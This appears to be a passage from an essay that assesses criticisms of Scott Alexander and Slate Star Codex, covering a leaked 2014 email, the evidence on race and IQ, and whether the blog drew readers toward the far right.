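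Some readers objected to his use of a private email that might not be genuine. He replied that he had made the inquiries described above, marked the email as alleged at the top of the piece, and offered a public apology in his opening notes. He said he had meant to include "enough disclaimers to make a tax lawyer blush". This is a reasonable answer about authenticity, but it doesn't address the separate worry that Alexander had asked for secrecy, although the email had been circulating for years by then.

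Others complained that he only listed statements outside the range of acceptable opinion and never showed that they were false. This complaint fails against a history of what Alexander has said, because a historian can show that someone held a view without refuting it. It has more force against anyone who calls the view pseudoscience, as Sandifer does, because that is a claim about the evidence.

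In *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (1996), an American Psychological Association task force found no direct support for a genetic explanation of the gap between black and white Americans' average test scores, and said that nobody knew what caused it. In a 2012 *American Psychologist* review of later research, Richard Nisbett and colleagues reported that the gap had narrowed by about five IQ points, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain.

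So the evidence doesn't support "probably partially correct". It is compatible with "non-provably not-correct", but that description fits many other hypotheses, and few people would risk their career in a private email over a hypothesis that merely hasn't been disproved.

A supporter of Thorstad asked Alexander's defenders a better question: if Alexander merely thinks the subject is worth discussing, why hasn't he disowned the email? Judging by the Hanania review, the reason is probably that he still partly holds the view, though he might instead have refused on principle or thought that any answer would only prolong the story.

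### Whether the blog recruited for the far right

The evidence on Sandifer's most serious charge amply shows that the far right was welcome at Slate Star Codex, but it includes very little about what happened to the other readers. Alexander listed Nick Land's work among the blogs he recommended. In 2014 a regular commenter described his outlook as "ultra-authoritarian fascism". Alexander told him, according to the Miniver blogger, "I am hard to creep out, and you are creeping me out", but let him stay. A few months later Alexander asked readers to help the man with money and praised his "rare honesty and insight".

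A commenter in the thread started by the user "Sokka shot first" described how a forum like this can change without anyone recruiting. A newcomer admires the well-informed discussion, then sees somebody say something horrible and notices that nobody minds. He objects politely, argues for a while, finds that he is becoming a hostile crank and gives up. If enough people like him leave, those who remain will be the ones comfortable with the remark. This is one person's experience, but it's a plausible account of how requiring politeness towards every opinion can end up favouring some opinions.

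The Scholar's Stage disagrees about who was there, saying that feminists outnumbered neoreactionaries in the comments. Even an exact count wouldn't show whether the blog turned readers into white nationalists, since it could have converted a few or attracted many who already held those views. Showing that would require following the same readers over several years and comparing them with similar people who read something else, and Sandifer's list contains no such evidence.

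Aaronson, defending Alexander, took the central thesis of the Times article to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He cheerfully agreed, in the sense that if you teach people to think for themselves, some will think bad things, and he thought the benefit was worth the risk. But this assumes that the readers who went wrong did so by thinking for themselves. Some may have followed a trusted writer's link to Land or another neoreactionary.

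In the 2014 email, Alexander wrote that his FAQ refuting the reactionaries had possibly inspired some of the recent media interest in them, though he couldn't prove it. He mentioned this publicity as a point in the FAQ's favour.
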